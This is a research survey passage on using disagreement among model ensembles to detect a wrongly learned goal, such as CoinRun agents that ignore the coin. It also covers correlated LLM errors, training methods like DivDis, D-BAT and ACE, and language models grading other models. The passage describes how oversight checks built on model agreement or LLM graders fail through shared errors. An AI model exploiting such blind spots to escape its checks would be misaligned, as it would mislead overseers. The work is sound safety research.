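McCoy and colleagues attribute the variation to a training process that has many equally good solutions and is only weakly biased towards any of them. They suggest that stronger built-in biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, would make runs more consistent. Stronger biases would also make an ensemble less useful for detecting errors, unless they favoured the right solution.

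They also cite earlier experiments with small networks. In one, researchers trained 100 copies each of six types of network on data that fitted either of two rules. Some types learned the same rule in every run, while others varied between runs. In another, most of 5,000 networks failed to combine what they had learned in new ways, but a small number succeeded, much as in the 2% example.

Two runs can score differently without having learned different things, because a finite test set adds noise. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which would fall to an estimated 0.21 with unlimited test data. For the larger model, it would fall from 2.24 to 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences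 between runs. Test-set noise of this size can't explain a range from 0% to 66%.

### When the data leave a choice

The usual name for this kind of variation, underspecification, comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on data like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and which one the procedure returns is arbitrary.

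They contrast this with structural failure, where the training data reward the wrong cue. Their example is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect information that isn't in the picture, so a model that ignores them scores worse. Every model that scores well will therefore use the marks, and an ensemble of these models will agree, including on pictures without marks.

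Underspecified models can look identical until the input data changes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect an eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two had nearly the same calibration (the match between predicted and actual rates of disease) on the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on a fifth type.

They also trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, from different seeds, and fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger one, BiT, from a single pretrained network. They tested both on ordinary photographs from ImageNet and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The first two columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the last two are derived from the first two.

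| Model and test set | Accuracy | Pairs that disagree | Same wrong answer, at least | Share of a member's errors, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 34% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | 23.2% | 31% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 54% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | 22.7% | 47% |

Two ResNets give the same answer on 49.1% of ObjectNet pictures. They can't both be right on more than 25.9%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 23.2%. Disagreement rises a lot after the shift to ObjectNet, which is encouraging, but so does the number of shared errors.

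The BiT models make far fewer errors than the ResNets, but each shares at least 47% of its ObjectNet errors with the model it is compared with. Their common pretraining is one possible reason. These figures are minimums, so they don't prove that the BiT models share a larger proportion of their errors than the ResNets do.

An image classifier can also be wrong in hundreds of ways, so two ensemble members that are both wrong will often disagree. A CoinRun agent beside the coin can only go for it or run on, so any two members that run on will agree.

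The original CoinRun training is underspecified by D'Amour and colleagues' definition, since both goals earn full reward. But the reported failures were as consistent as structural failures. Underspecification allows runs to differ, yet nearly every run may still learn the same goal if that goal is much easier for the network to learn.

### Reading accuracy from agreement

Engineers sometimes use agreement between models to estimate accuracy on a whole batch of new, unlabelled data instead of to judge a single decision. The simplest method works because two runs of the same training often disagree on about as many examples as either one gets wrong. For the ResNets, this estimate would have been far too high. They disagreed on 51% of ObjectNet pictures, which suggests an accuracy of 49%, but their actual accuracy was 26%.

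Agreement can also be used to rank models, which is less demanding because it only requires that models with higher agreement tend to have higher accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this and nine other ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The table gives the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy for seven of the datasets. A correlation of 1 means that both put the models in the same order.

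| Dataset | Test examples | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificially corrupted pictures | 0.99 |
| ObjectNet | Objects from unusual viewpoints | 0.97 |
| PACS | A style of picture missing from training | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds shown on land | 0.47 |
| CelebA | Men with blond hair | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of women who are ill | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples from other hospitals | −0.64 |

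Agreement works very well when the shift makes pictures harder to recognize. It works badly on Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, where a cue that usually matched the label in training now misleads. In the training pictures, for example, most waterbirds had water behind them and most blond people were women. These datasets are the closest parallel to a coin that was always beside the wall in training.

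Yu and colleagues also checked whether the failures came from testing on only one subgroup. They predicted accuracy separately for each of the seven categories in PACS, which have no strong misleading cue, and the correlations for agreement stayed between 0.68 and 0.92. They conclude that misleading cues play a key role in the failures.

Simple arithmetic shows how a correlation can become negative. Suppose there are two possible answers, and two models are each right with probability a, independently of each other. They agree with probability

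a² + (1 − a)².

This agreement rate is 82% when a is 0.9, falls to 50% when a is 0.5, and rises back to 82% when a is 0.1. When accuracy is below one half, less accurate models agree more often. For example, models that label birds by their background will all mislabel nearly every waterbird on land.

This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement did well (0.82) on detecting toxic comments, another task with two answers. The subgroup evidence is thin, since each of the three correlations comes from only 30 models and the CelebA group has just 180 pictures. The correlations are also across whole models, so they don't show how often disagreement would catch an individual error.

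### Ensembles that start from the same place

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) trained networks to sort small pictures into ten categories and measured how often two networks in an ensemble gave the same wrong label. Two ResNets trained with different random seeds did so in 10.5% of comparisons. The rate would be about 0.7% if each network erred independently on a quarter of the pictures and picked a wrong label at random.

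They compared these networks with others from a single "basin", a region of weights throughout which the network performs well. Two networks share a basin if every blend of their weights along a straight line between them also performs well. They trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights on different halves of the data, then used blends of the two as the ensemble's members. These members gave the same wrong label in 19.7% of comparisons, nearly twice as often as the networks with different seeds. Their majority vote was right 71% of the time, compared with 77% for the networks with different seeds.

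A second architecture gave similar results, and the simplest networks showed a smaller difference. The test pictures were ordinary, and the figures for different seeds come from only two ensembles per architecture. Blends of two networks are also probably more alike than separately fine-tuned copies would be.

Still, the result is a reason for caution about ensembles that save compute by starting all their members from one trained network. Many of those members may stay in the same loss basin and make the same mistakes.

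But copies that start from the same pretrained weights can still end up in different basins. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work on the 100 BERT copies, which found that those relying on word overlap and those using grammar lay in separate basins. Engineers could check for this before relying on an ensemble. If all its members lie in one basin, that is a reason to expect shared errors, though separate basins don't guarantee that the members have learned different goals.

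### When an ensemble is likely to split

Suppose a fraction p of training runs learn the intended goal and the rest all learn one proxy. An ensemble of five contains both kinds with probability

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵.

If each training run has probability p of learning one goal and otherwise learns the other, the chance that five independently trained policies don't all learn the same goal is about 10% when p is 2%, 67% when p is 20%, and 94% when p is 50%. Ensembles are therefore most useful when a training run is about equally likely to produce either goal. This is more likely when the network can learn the cues for both goals about equally easily, as with the red and green grids.

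Separately trained policies may also learn different goals when some training levels distinguish the goals, but too few to determine which one every run learns. CoinRun agents trained with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels would be a natural place to look for this disagreement.

Ensemble members are likely to learn the same wrong goal when its cue is much easier to learn than the intended cue, or when the training data reward the wrong cue. Starting all the members from one pretrained network probably increases the risk.

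None of these studies tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of agents would reveal a wrong goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each agent separately, LEEP and ExpGen used ensembles but on levels where the goal had not changed, and Trinh and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a single agent.

A direct test would take little compute. Langosco and colleagues report about 30 GPU hours per training run, so training ten CoinRun agents would take about 300. Experimenters could then run the agents on levels with moved coins and record, in each frame near the coin, whether any agent would go for it. If none did, up to about a quarter of training runs might still produce an agent that goes for the coin. With 100 agents and about 3,000 GPU hours, the same result would lower that limit to about 3%.

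## Shared errors among large language models

Engineers who can't get enough variety by retraining one network could compare models from different developers. Those models differ in architecture, training data and human feedback, so they may not share the biases that lead several runs of one procedure to the same mistake. Large language models are useful for checking this because many organisations have trained them separately and they can all be given the same tests. The tests reveal shared wrong answers rather than shared wrong goals, but in either case the models in an ensemble would agree, so comparing them wouldn't expose the error.

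### Choosing the same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares every pair of models on two public leaderboards. It measures how often both models picked the same wrong option on the questions they both answered wrongly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
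| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

The chance rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions in 1,800 pairings. Kim and colleagues found that the models' deviations from human ratings correlated at about 0.65 between models of average accuracy from different companies.

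When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only somewhat more often if they came from the same company, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. Accuracy made a larger difference than company on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer on about 60% of the Helm questions both got wrong, and the rate rose to about 74% when each model was one standard deviation more accurate. On HuggingFace, the same increase in accuracy raised the rate only from 40% to 45%.

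Models from different brands may not be separate models. A Google model and one from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions on the test, and they gave the same answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two.

### Similarity beyond accuracy

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

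κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would match if each drew an answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models with the same accuracy would reach. If they give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

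a₁ · a₂ + (1 − a₁) · (1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

With four options and a₁ = a₂ = 0.8, the expected agreement is 65.3%. If the models actually agree 80% of the time, κ is 0.42. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always give the same answer with certainty.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured each model's average similarity to other developers' models in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups were clearly more alike. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues don't think difficulty explains the trend.

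### Other reasons for agreement

Mistakes in the answer key could produce the same trend. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer are counted as sharing an error. Suppose 3% of four-option questions have a wrong key, and the models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the wrong options. Two models that really answer 60% of questions correctly will give the same answer to about 36% of the questions they both appear to miss, which is close to chance. For two models that really answer 90% correctly, the figure is about 73%, because most of the questions they both appear to miss have a wrong key. Their κ is also higher, at 0.19 instead of 0.02. A few wrong keys could therefore account for part of the published trend, though this doesn't show that the trend is false.

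Test writers include some wrong options that are meant to tempt, but both chance rates above assume that mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options. If one wrong option attracts 80% of the mistakes and two others attract 10% each, two independent models that are both wrong will give the same answer 66% of the time, which is more than the average on Helm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore calculates a separate chance rate for each question, based on how often other models give the same wrong answer to it.

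Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, partly corrected for chance agreement when comparing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Ding estimated the chance rate by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions, which accounts for a model's preference for certain answer letters but not for questions with one tempting wrong option. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude model chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 questions they both missed (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. The figures were 10 of 14 (71%) against 38% for the middle model, and 6 of 12 (50%) against 27% for the largest, though this last gap could be due to chance. All four models missed the same six questions, but Ding warns that some questions in the test seem ambiguous or mislabelled.

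Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found little sign of shared gaps in knowledge among 24 models. The study looked for sets of questions that the models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model. Without that model, the patterns beyond overall skill were weaker but did not disappear. The analysis looks for patterns across questions, so it can't rule out that many models choose the same wrong option on a single question.

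These causes have different consequences for an agent that asks for help when its models disagree. A wrong answer key is harmless, because the models are right. A tempting wrong option is as bad as any other cause, because the models agree and the agent gets no warning. Such options can also occur outside tests, without anyone planting them. The right-hand end of the level in CoinRun was one example, since going there had earned full reward in every training level.

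### Answers without options

Numerical answers avoid the problem of a short list of options. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. An error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single noisy forecaster.

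That conclusion is too strong, because every model's error is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve to yes, and two forecasters choose probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of each other and of the outcome. The outcome contributes a variance of 0.25 to both errors, and each forecaster's choice adds 0.04. The errors therefore correlate at 0.25/0.29, or 0.86, even though the forecasts are independent.

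Comparing the models with the Metaculus community gives a rough estimate of how much of the 0.77 correlation comes from outcomes no one could have predicted. The average squared error was 0.084 for the community and between 0.161 and 0.183 for the models. If the community had captured everything that anyone could have known in advance, the remaining surprises alone would make the models' errors correlate at about 0.5, and the rest of the correlation would come from mistakes the models share. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the correlation doesn't reflect this shared error.

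*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* tested rough numerical estimates of the kind physicists call Fermi problems. In this 2026 study of 15 models, the errors of two estimates correlated at 0.91 if they came from the same model and at 0.59 if they came from different models. With a correlation of r, the average of n estimates is about as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

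independent ones. Thirty estimates are therefore worth about 1.1 independent estimates if one model makes them all, and 1.65 if they come from different models. Switching models does help, but not much, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

### A failed vote can still give a warning

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each, and its results show why accuracy is a poor test of an ensemble meant for caution. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This average is too high if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single model always agrees with itself. A majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

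Voting among fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy, about 75%, would have been right roughly 98% of the time. The actual vote fell well short of that, so the models' errors overlap. Manrique and colleagues conclude that consensus won't make legal answers more reliable, which is right if the aim is to choose an answer.

An ensemble can decide when to abstain more easily than it can choose the right answer, because a warning needs only one member to dissent, whereas a vote succeeds only if the right answer gets the most votes. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote was wrong on about 48 questions, and all the models were wrong on only five of those. A rule that acted only on unanimous answers would have acted on at most five of the vote's errors, or about 10%. Three of those five may not have been errors, because one question depended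 on a document the models never saw, one was ambiguous and one concerned a disputed doctrine. Consensus sampling also makes use of minority dissent, since a few sound members can hold back an output that the majority favours.

The models split on 205 of the 305 questions, so the rule would have referred 67% of the questions to a person, even though Gemini alone would have answered 181 of those 205 correctly. A looser rule that ignored a few dissenters would refer fewer questions but lose much of the protection. On 27 questions, at least 12 of the 15 models were wrong, usually in the same way. The looser rule would miss many of these questions, which account for more than half of the vote's errors.

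Ensembles of three models give less warning of errors. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four such ensembles on 200 radiology questions and counted "synchronized failures", in which all three members chose the same wrong option. When the models saw only the question, the ensembles' votes were wrong on 17% of questions and synchronized failures occurred on 5.9%, so a rule of accepting only unanimous answers would have missed about 35% of the errors. When the models could also read a passage retrieved from a medical reference site, the votes were wrong less often but synchronized failures increased slightly, so the rule would have missed about 45% of the errors.

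Models from different developers can still make the same errors if they are given the same faulty information. In an ensemble of Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models, retrieved passages reduced voting errors from 29 to 26 but raised unanimous errors from 14 to 18. The numbers are small, but a likely reason for the increase is that all three models read the same passage, so a misleading one would mislead them all.

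The models' own certainty would not have reliably revealed these errors. Wind and colleagues measured how consistently each model repeated its answer. Without the retrieved passages, average consistency was 94.9% for right answers and 87.8% for wrong answers that could lead to serious harm. Ding found that when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's repeated answers to a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

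In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, from eight families. Five of the models were from the Qwen2.5 family. Per-question scores correlated at 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. On 2.5% of the questions in one large test, the best model was right but the others outvoted it, which Bugaud attributes to families making the same mistakes. Giving each family a single vote corrected 26% of these cases, but it gave weak families more influence, and overall accuracy fell from 86.70% to 86.57%.

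A rule that abstains whenever the models disagree would have abstained in each of these cases where the best model was outvoted. All 17 models were wrong at once on only 1.1% of the questions, while voting was wrong on about 13%. The table compares what a unanimity rule would have done in each case. The clinical figures are averages over the four ensembles.

| Ensemble | Questions sent to a person | Voting errors without a warning |
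|---|---|---|
| 15 models, Colombian law | at least 67% | at most 10% |
| 17 models, pictures | at least 57% | at most about 8% |
| Three clinical models, question only | not reported | about 35% |
| Three clinical models, retrieved passage | not reported | about 45% |

The tests differ too much to show exactly how much an extra member helps. The larger ensembles also included some weak models, which often disagree with the others and so produce more warnings and more needless questions. Replacing them with stronger models would probably reduce both, since Kim and colleagues found that when accurate models err, they more often give the same wrong answer.

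Adding models to an ensemble doesn't remove all unanimous errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models contradicted the human label on 38 items in one task, 8 in a second and 4 in a third, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some items are harder than others, which could produce this pattern even if the models had no fault in common. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) gave four models 3,000 yes-or-no items about the world's writing systems, and they were unanimously wrong on 172, all of which a unanimity rule would have missed. Independent models would fail together that often only if each were wrong about 49% of the time.

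Asking for help may also fail to catch a shared error if the mentor is another language model. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others against its own answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Goel and colleagues tested nine models as graders and found that each gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after accounting for accuracy.

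### From answers to actions

These tests measure models' knowledge, not their goals. A model with the wrong goal may be able to give the right answer and still act differently, just as a capable CoinRun agent can clear every obstacle and run past the coin. Two models may therefore share a misconception about Colombian law, or even answer every question alike, and still have different goals. Developers may instil different goals because they reward different behaviour, or similar ones because they reward much the same behaviour and train on much the same text. The studies above can't settle this, because none of them tested models where a goal that fitted their training conflicted with the intended one.

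Competent models converge on the right option in a multiple-choice question, but models from different developers would rarely word an email the same way, so a rule that required identical actions would trigger a request for help almost every time. Engineers would have to decide which differences matter, for example by comparing only whether each model would reply to an email, forward it or delete it. They would then miss a wrong goal that showed only in the differences they had chosen to ignore.

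## Training policies to disagree

Comparing policies can't reveal a wrong goal that every training run produces. Engineers could train the members of an ensemble to differ wherever the training data allow it, rather than wait for a policy with a different goal to arise by chance or come from another developer. Researchers introduced the two best-known methods in 2022, for classifiers rather than agents. Each needs some unlabelled examples from the new situation, meaning inputs without the right answers.

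### Heads with independent answers

Suppose every cow in a set of training pictures stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. A classifier can then label all of them correctly by looking at either the animal or the background. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use this example in *Diversify and Disambiguate* to explain their method, DivDis. It trains one network with several output layers, called heads, that share the earlier layers. Each head is trained to label the training pictures correctly, while the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures are made as close to statistically independent as possible. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads differ most, and the engineers keep the head that gets the most of these right.

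The first stage minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ · Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) + λ₂ · Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)),

where L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled data, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The middle term is the mutual information between two heads' answers across the unlabelled pictures:

I(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) = KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) · p(ŷⱼ) ).

This mutual information is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. (The earlier measure of disagreement used the mutual information between an action and the member choosing it, so a high value meant disagreement.) The last term stops a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label.

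Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand, and the first head classifies them by background. The table shows three possible second heads.

| Second head | Pictures on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Also goes by the background | All | 0.69 nats |
| Reverses the first head's answers | None | 0.69 nats |
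| Goes by the animal | Half | 0 |

Rewarding different answers would favour the second row, where the new head uses the same background and only reverses the label, whereas rewarding independence would favour the third row.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, where every bird in the training set appeared on its usual background. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 labels, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two. Using labels to pick the better member of an ordinary ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%, so training the members separately had evidently not produced one that relied on the bird. On tissue samples from a new hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, and the best of five other methods scored 86.7%.

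It did less well on a standard test of classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels for each group, but only 40.6% without them.

### One new model at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, published a similar method, D-BAT, in the same month. It trains the first model normally, then trains a second, separate model to fit the same labelled data and to contradict the first on unlabelled data. With two possible labels, 0 and 1, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled input is

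−ln( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. If both models give label 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second model instead gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

D-BAT provably works in a simple case where two features, such as colour and shape, predict the label equally well in training, and the first model uses only colour. If the unlabelled data consist of the combinations missing from training, the second model will use only shape.

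The table gives some of their results. In the first two tests, each picture joins a digit to an item of clothing or a vehicle. The digit always matches the label in training and is random afterwards. The last column gives results for when the unlabelled pictures came from a different source than the test pictures.

| Test | Ordinary model | D-BAT, unlabelled test pictures | D-BAT, other unlabelled pictures |
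|---|---|---|---|
| Digit and clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit and vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

These scores are for the better of two models, which the experimenters chose using labelled validation data, so D-BAT also needs outside information to choose between its models. On photographs of office and household objects, where no single misleading cue dominated, D-BAT raised accuracy only from 50.4% to 51.1%.

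### The mix of unlabelled examples

Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. If the unlabelled pictures include only cows on sand and camels on grass, a head that classifies by animal and one that classifies by background disagree on every picture. Their mutual information is 0.69 nats, the maximum, so DivDis penalises the pair it is meant to find.

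D-BAT has the opposite weakness. If half of the unlabelled pictures show the usual combinations, it still rewards the second model for contradicting the first on those pictures, even though the first model is right about them.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) independently confirmed both criticisms by varying how often the misleading cue matched the true label in the unlabelled data. D-BAT did best when the cue never matched, and DivDis when it matched half the time. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy at other match rates. When the cue always matched, neither method did better than guessing, because no unlabelled picture could separate the two rules.

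An engineer who doesn't know which cue is misleading can't measure this mix, so they can't easily tell which method to use. Benoit and colleagues also found that replacing the best architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and that training more than two models brought no meaningful improvement.

### Two heads in CoinRun

One way to train disagreeing policies in CoinRun is to give a policy two heads, train both to act well in the ordinary levels, and use the DivDis objective to push them apart on levels with moved coins. But two heads can satisfy the objective's mutual information term without disagreeing. Suppose the only choice is between left and right. A head that always goes right has zero mutual information with any other head, because a constant answer is independent of everything. Two heads that both always go right would therefore satisfy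 the term perfectly. The balancing term could force each head to go left in some share of the frames, but a head that sought the wall would then have to turn back for no reason.

D-BAT would at least push the second policy to go left. But if some of the unlabelled frames show the coin ahead, it would push the policy left there too, away from the coin. To avoid this, the engineers would have to supply only frames with the coin behind the character, which would require them to suspect already that the coin might matter.

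Having the heads judge success works better than having them choose actions. In the ordinary levels, a successful frame shows the character touching both the coin and the end wall, and an unsuccessful one shows it touching neither. The unlabelled levels then have to include some frames where the character touches a coin far from the wall and others where it stands at a wall with no coin. One head can count touching the coin as success and the other can count reaching the wall, just as one head went by the animal and the other by the background.

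Both kinds of frame have to be fairly common. If each makes up a quarter of the unlabelled frames and ordinary successes and failures make up the rest, two heads that both look for the wall have a mutual information of 0.69 nats, and separating them removes all of it. If only 1% of frames show a wall and 1% show a coin, separation can remove at most 0.056 nats, so the incentive to separate is much weaker.

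The engineers could then train a separate policy on each head's measure of success. The two policies would act alike until the coin was behind the character. Then one would turn back and the other would keep running. An agent that asked for help at that moment would do so in time, unlike the agents that asked at the wall. A single answer from a reliable mentor would also show which head to keep.

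### A claimed solution

Stuart Armstrong and colleagues report a result of this kind in their 2023 paper *CoinRun*. Their agent trained on ordinary levels, then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved. It received no reward on these levels, mostly moved right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps. The Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

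A "prudent" agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of 50,000 new levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. For a second agent, a person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the right goal. This agent then trained for 100,000 time steps in the new levels, with the chosen candidate as its reward, and got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

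Armstrong and colleagues say that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment, which is accurate for the prudent agent. The better-performing agent received no reward from the game, but it learned from the person's choice which reward was correct, the one fact missing from its training. Armstrong and colleagues also describe this agent's result as more than a fourfold improvement. That figure compares its margin over a simple agent that always moves right (16.20 points) with the standard agent's margin (3.63 points). The better-performing agent got the coin in about 21% more levels than the standard agent and still missed it in 28% of levels.

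Some of the gain might come from extra practice in the new levels, which the standard agent didn't have. A useful comparison would have been an agent that got extra practice with a reward for reaching the wall. But practice at running right wouldn't explain why the agent turned back for a coin in a level where the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

ACE hedges over goals because it produces candidate rewards as well as different policies. The prudent agent averages these rewards. Taking the coin ends the level, so an agent that values both goals equally may do best to touch the wall first and then go back for the coin, if it can. But averaging can't satisfy two goals that conflict more sharply, and asking a person is safer in that case.

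Armstrong and a coauthor worked at Aligned AI, the company that develops ACE. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it arrived at exactly the two goals that mattered. No one appears to have independently replicated the result.

### What the unlabelled levels must contain

ACE, like DivDis and D-BAT, had examples of the shift to learn from. An agent could perhaps collect such examples itself when it arrives somewhere new, as ACE's agent did in CoinRun. But a wrong move in CoinRun leads only to a restart, and exploration is harder to justify where mistakes are permanent.

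The engineers might instead generate levels in advance that vary in as many ways as they can manage. The coin would be in a different place in some of them, even if nobody had thought about its position. The minimax-regret method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues also relies on a wide range of levels, but it needs a reliable reward for the true goal in levels where the goals call for different actions. They suggest that future work could treat the goal as uncertain in those levels, as training for disagreement does.

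Varying everything also gives the heads many irrelevant ways to differ. If the background, the music and the character's colour all changed along with the coin, two heads could become independent because one relied on the background and the other on the colour, and both could still run past the coin. Lee and colleagues tested pictures made of four parts, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for each part scored 99.4% on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and only 53.4% on the hardest part, photographs of objects. Guessing would score 50%, and a model trained directly on the photographs scored 68.7%. The heads learned the easy features first, which is a problem because a wrong goal does most damage when the intended one is hard to learn.

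A model can disagree without using a new feature. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that if the unlabelled pictures are easy to tell apart from the training pictures, the second model can learn to recognize them and reverse its answers on them. They found that large networks did this more readily, and they reduced the weight on disagreement to as little as one millionth for some of these networks.

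### What forced disagreement costs

Disagreement is a less reliable sign of doubt when training has forced it. Two independent heads that each output "yes" on half of inputs will disagree on half of them. If only 5% of inputs are ambiguous, at least nine in ten of those disagreements are false alarms. The labelled data limit this effect, because the heads must still agree on inputs like those in training, but an agent that asked for help at every disagreement could ask far more often than the ambiguity warranted.

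In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) measured how encouraging an ensemble's members to make different predictions affects its accuracy. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, using four methods to encourage or discourage this diversity. Encouraging it improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it made 61% worse and had no significant effect on 29%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, strong encouragement lowered accuracy from 71.49% to 70.16%.

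Abe and colleagues' explanation is that large networks are already right, and confident, about most inputs. A training objective can't encourage disagreement only on the mistakes, since that would require identifying them first. They found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which encouraging diversity increased it the most. Discouraging diversity maintained or improved accuracy in 74% of 149 large-network ensembles.

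This evidence only partly applies to DivDis and D-BAT. Abe and colleagues encouraged disagreement on training pictures whose right answers were known, whereas DivDis and D-BAT encourage it only on other data. Abe and colleagues name the use of extra data as one of the exceptions in the earlier literature. They also judged each ensemble by its combined answer, and an ensemble that gives slightly worse answers may still give better warnings. Pagliardini and colleagues found such a case when they trained ensembles of four models to recognize five kinds of object and then tested them on unfamiliar kinds. Ordinary ensembles were often more than 90% confident about the unfamiliar objects, while D-BAT's ensembles were mostly less than 70% confident. On familiar objects, D-BAT's ensembles were only slightly less accurate, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

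### Later methods

There seems to be no direct reply to Abe and colleagues, but Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) come close in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Their method needs no examples from the new situation. During training, it picks out hard training pictures and encourages members to disagree on those, so it leaves most confident, correct answers alone. They report large improvements on ImageNet, both in accuracy after a shift and in detecting unfamiliar pictures.

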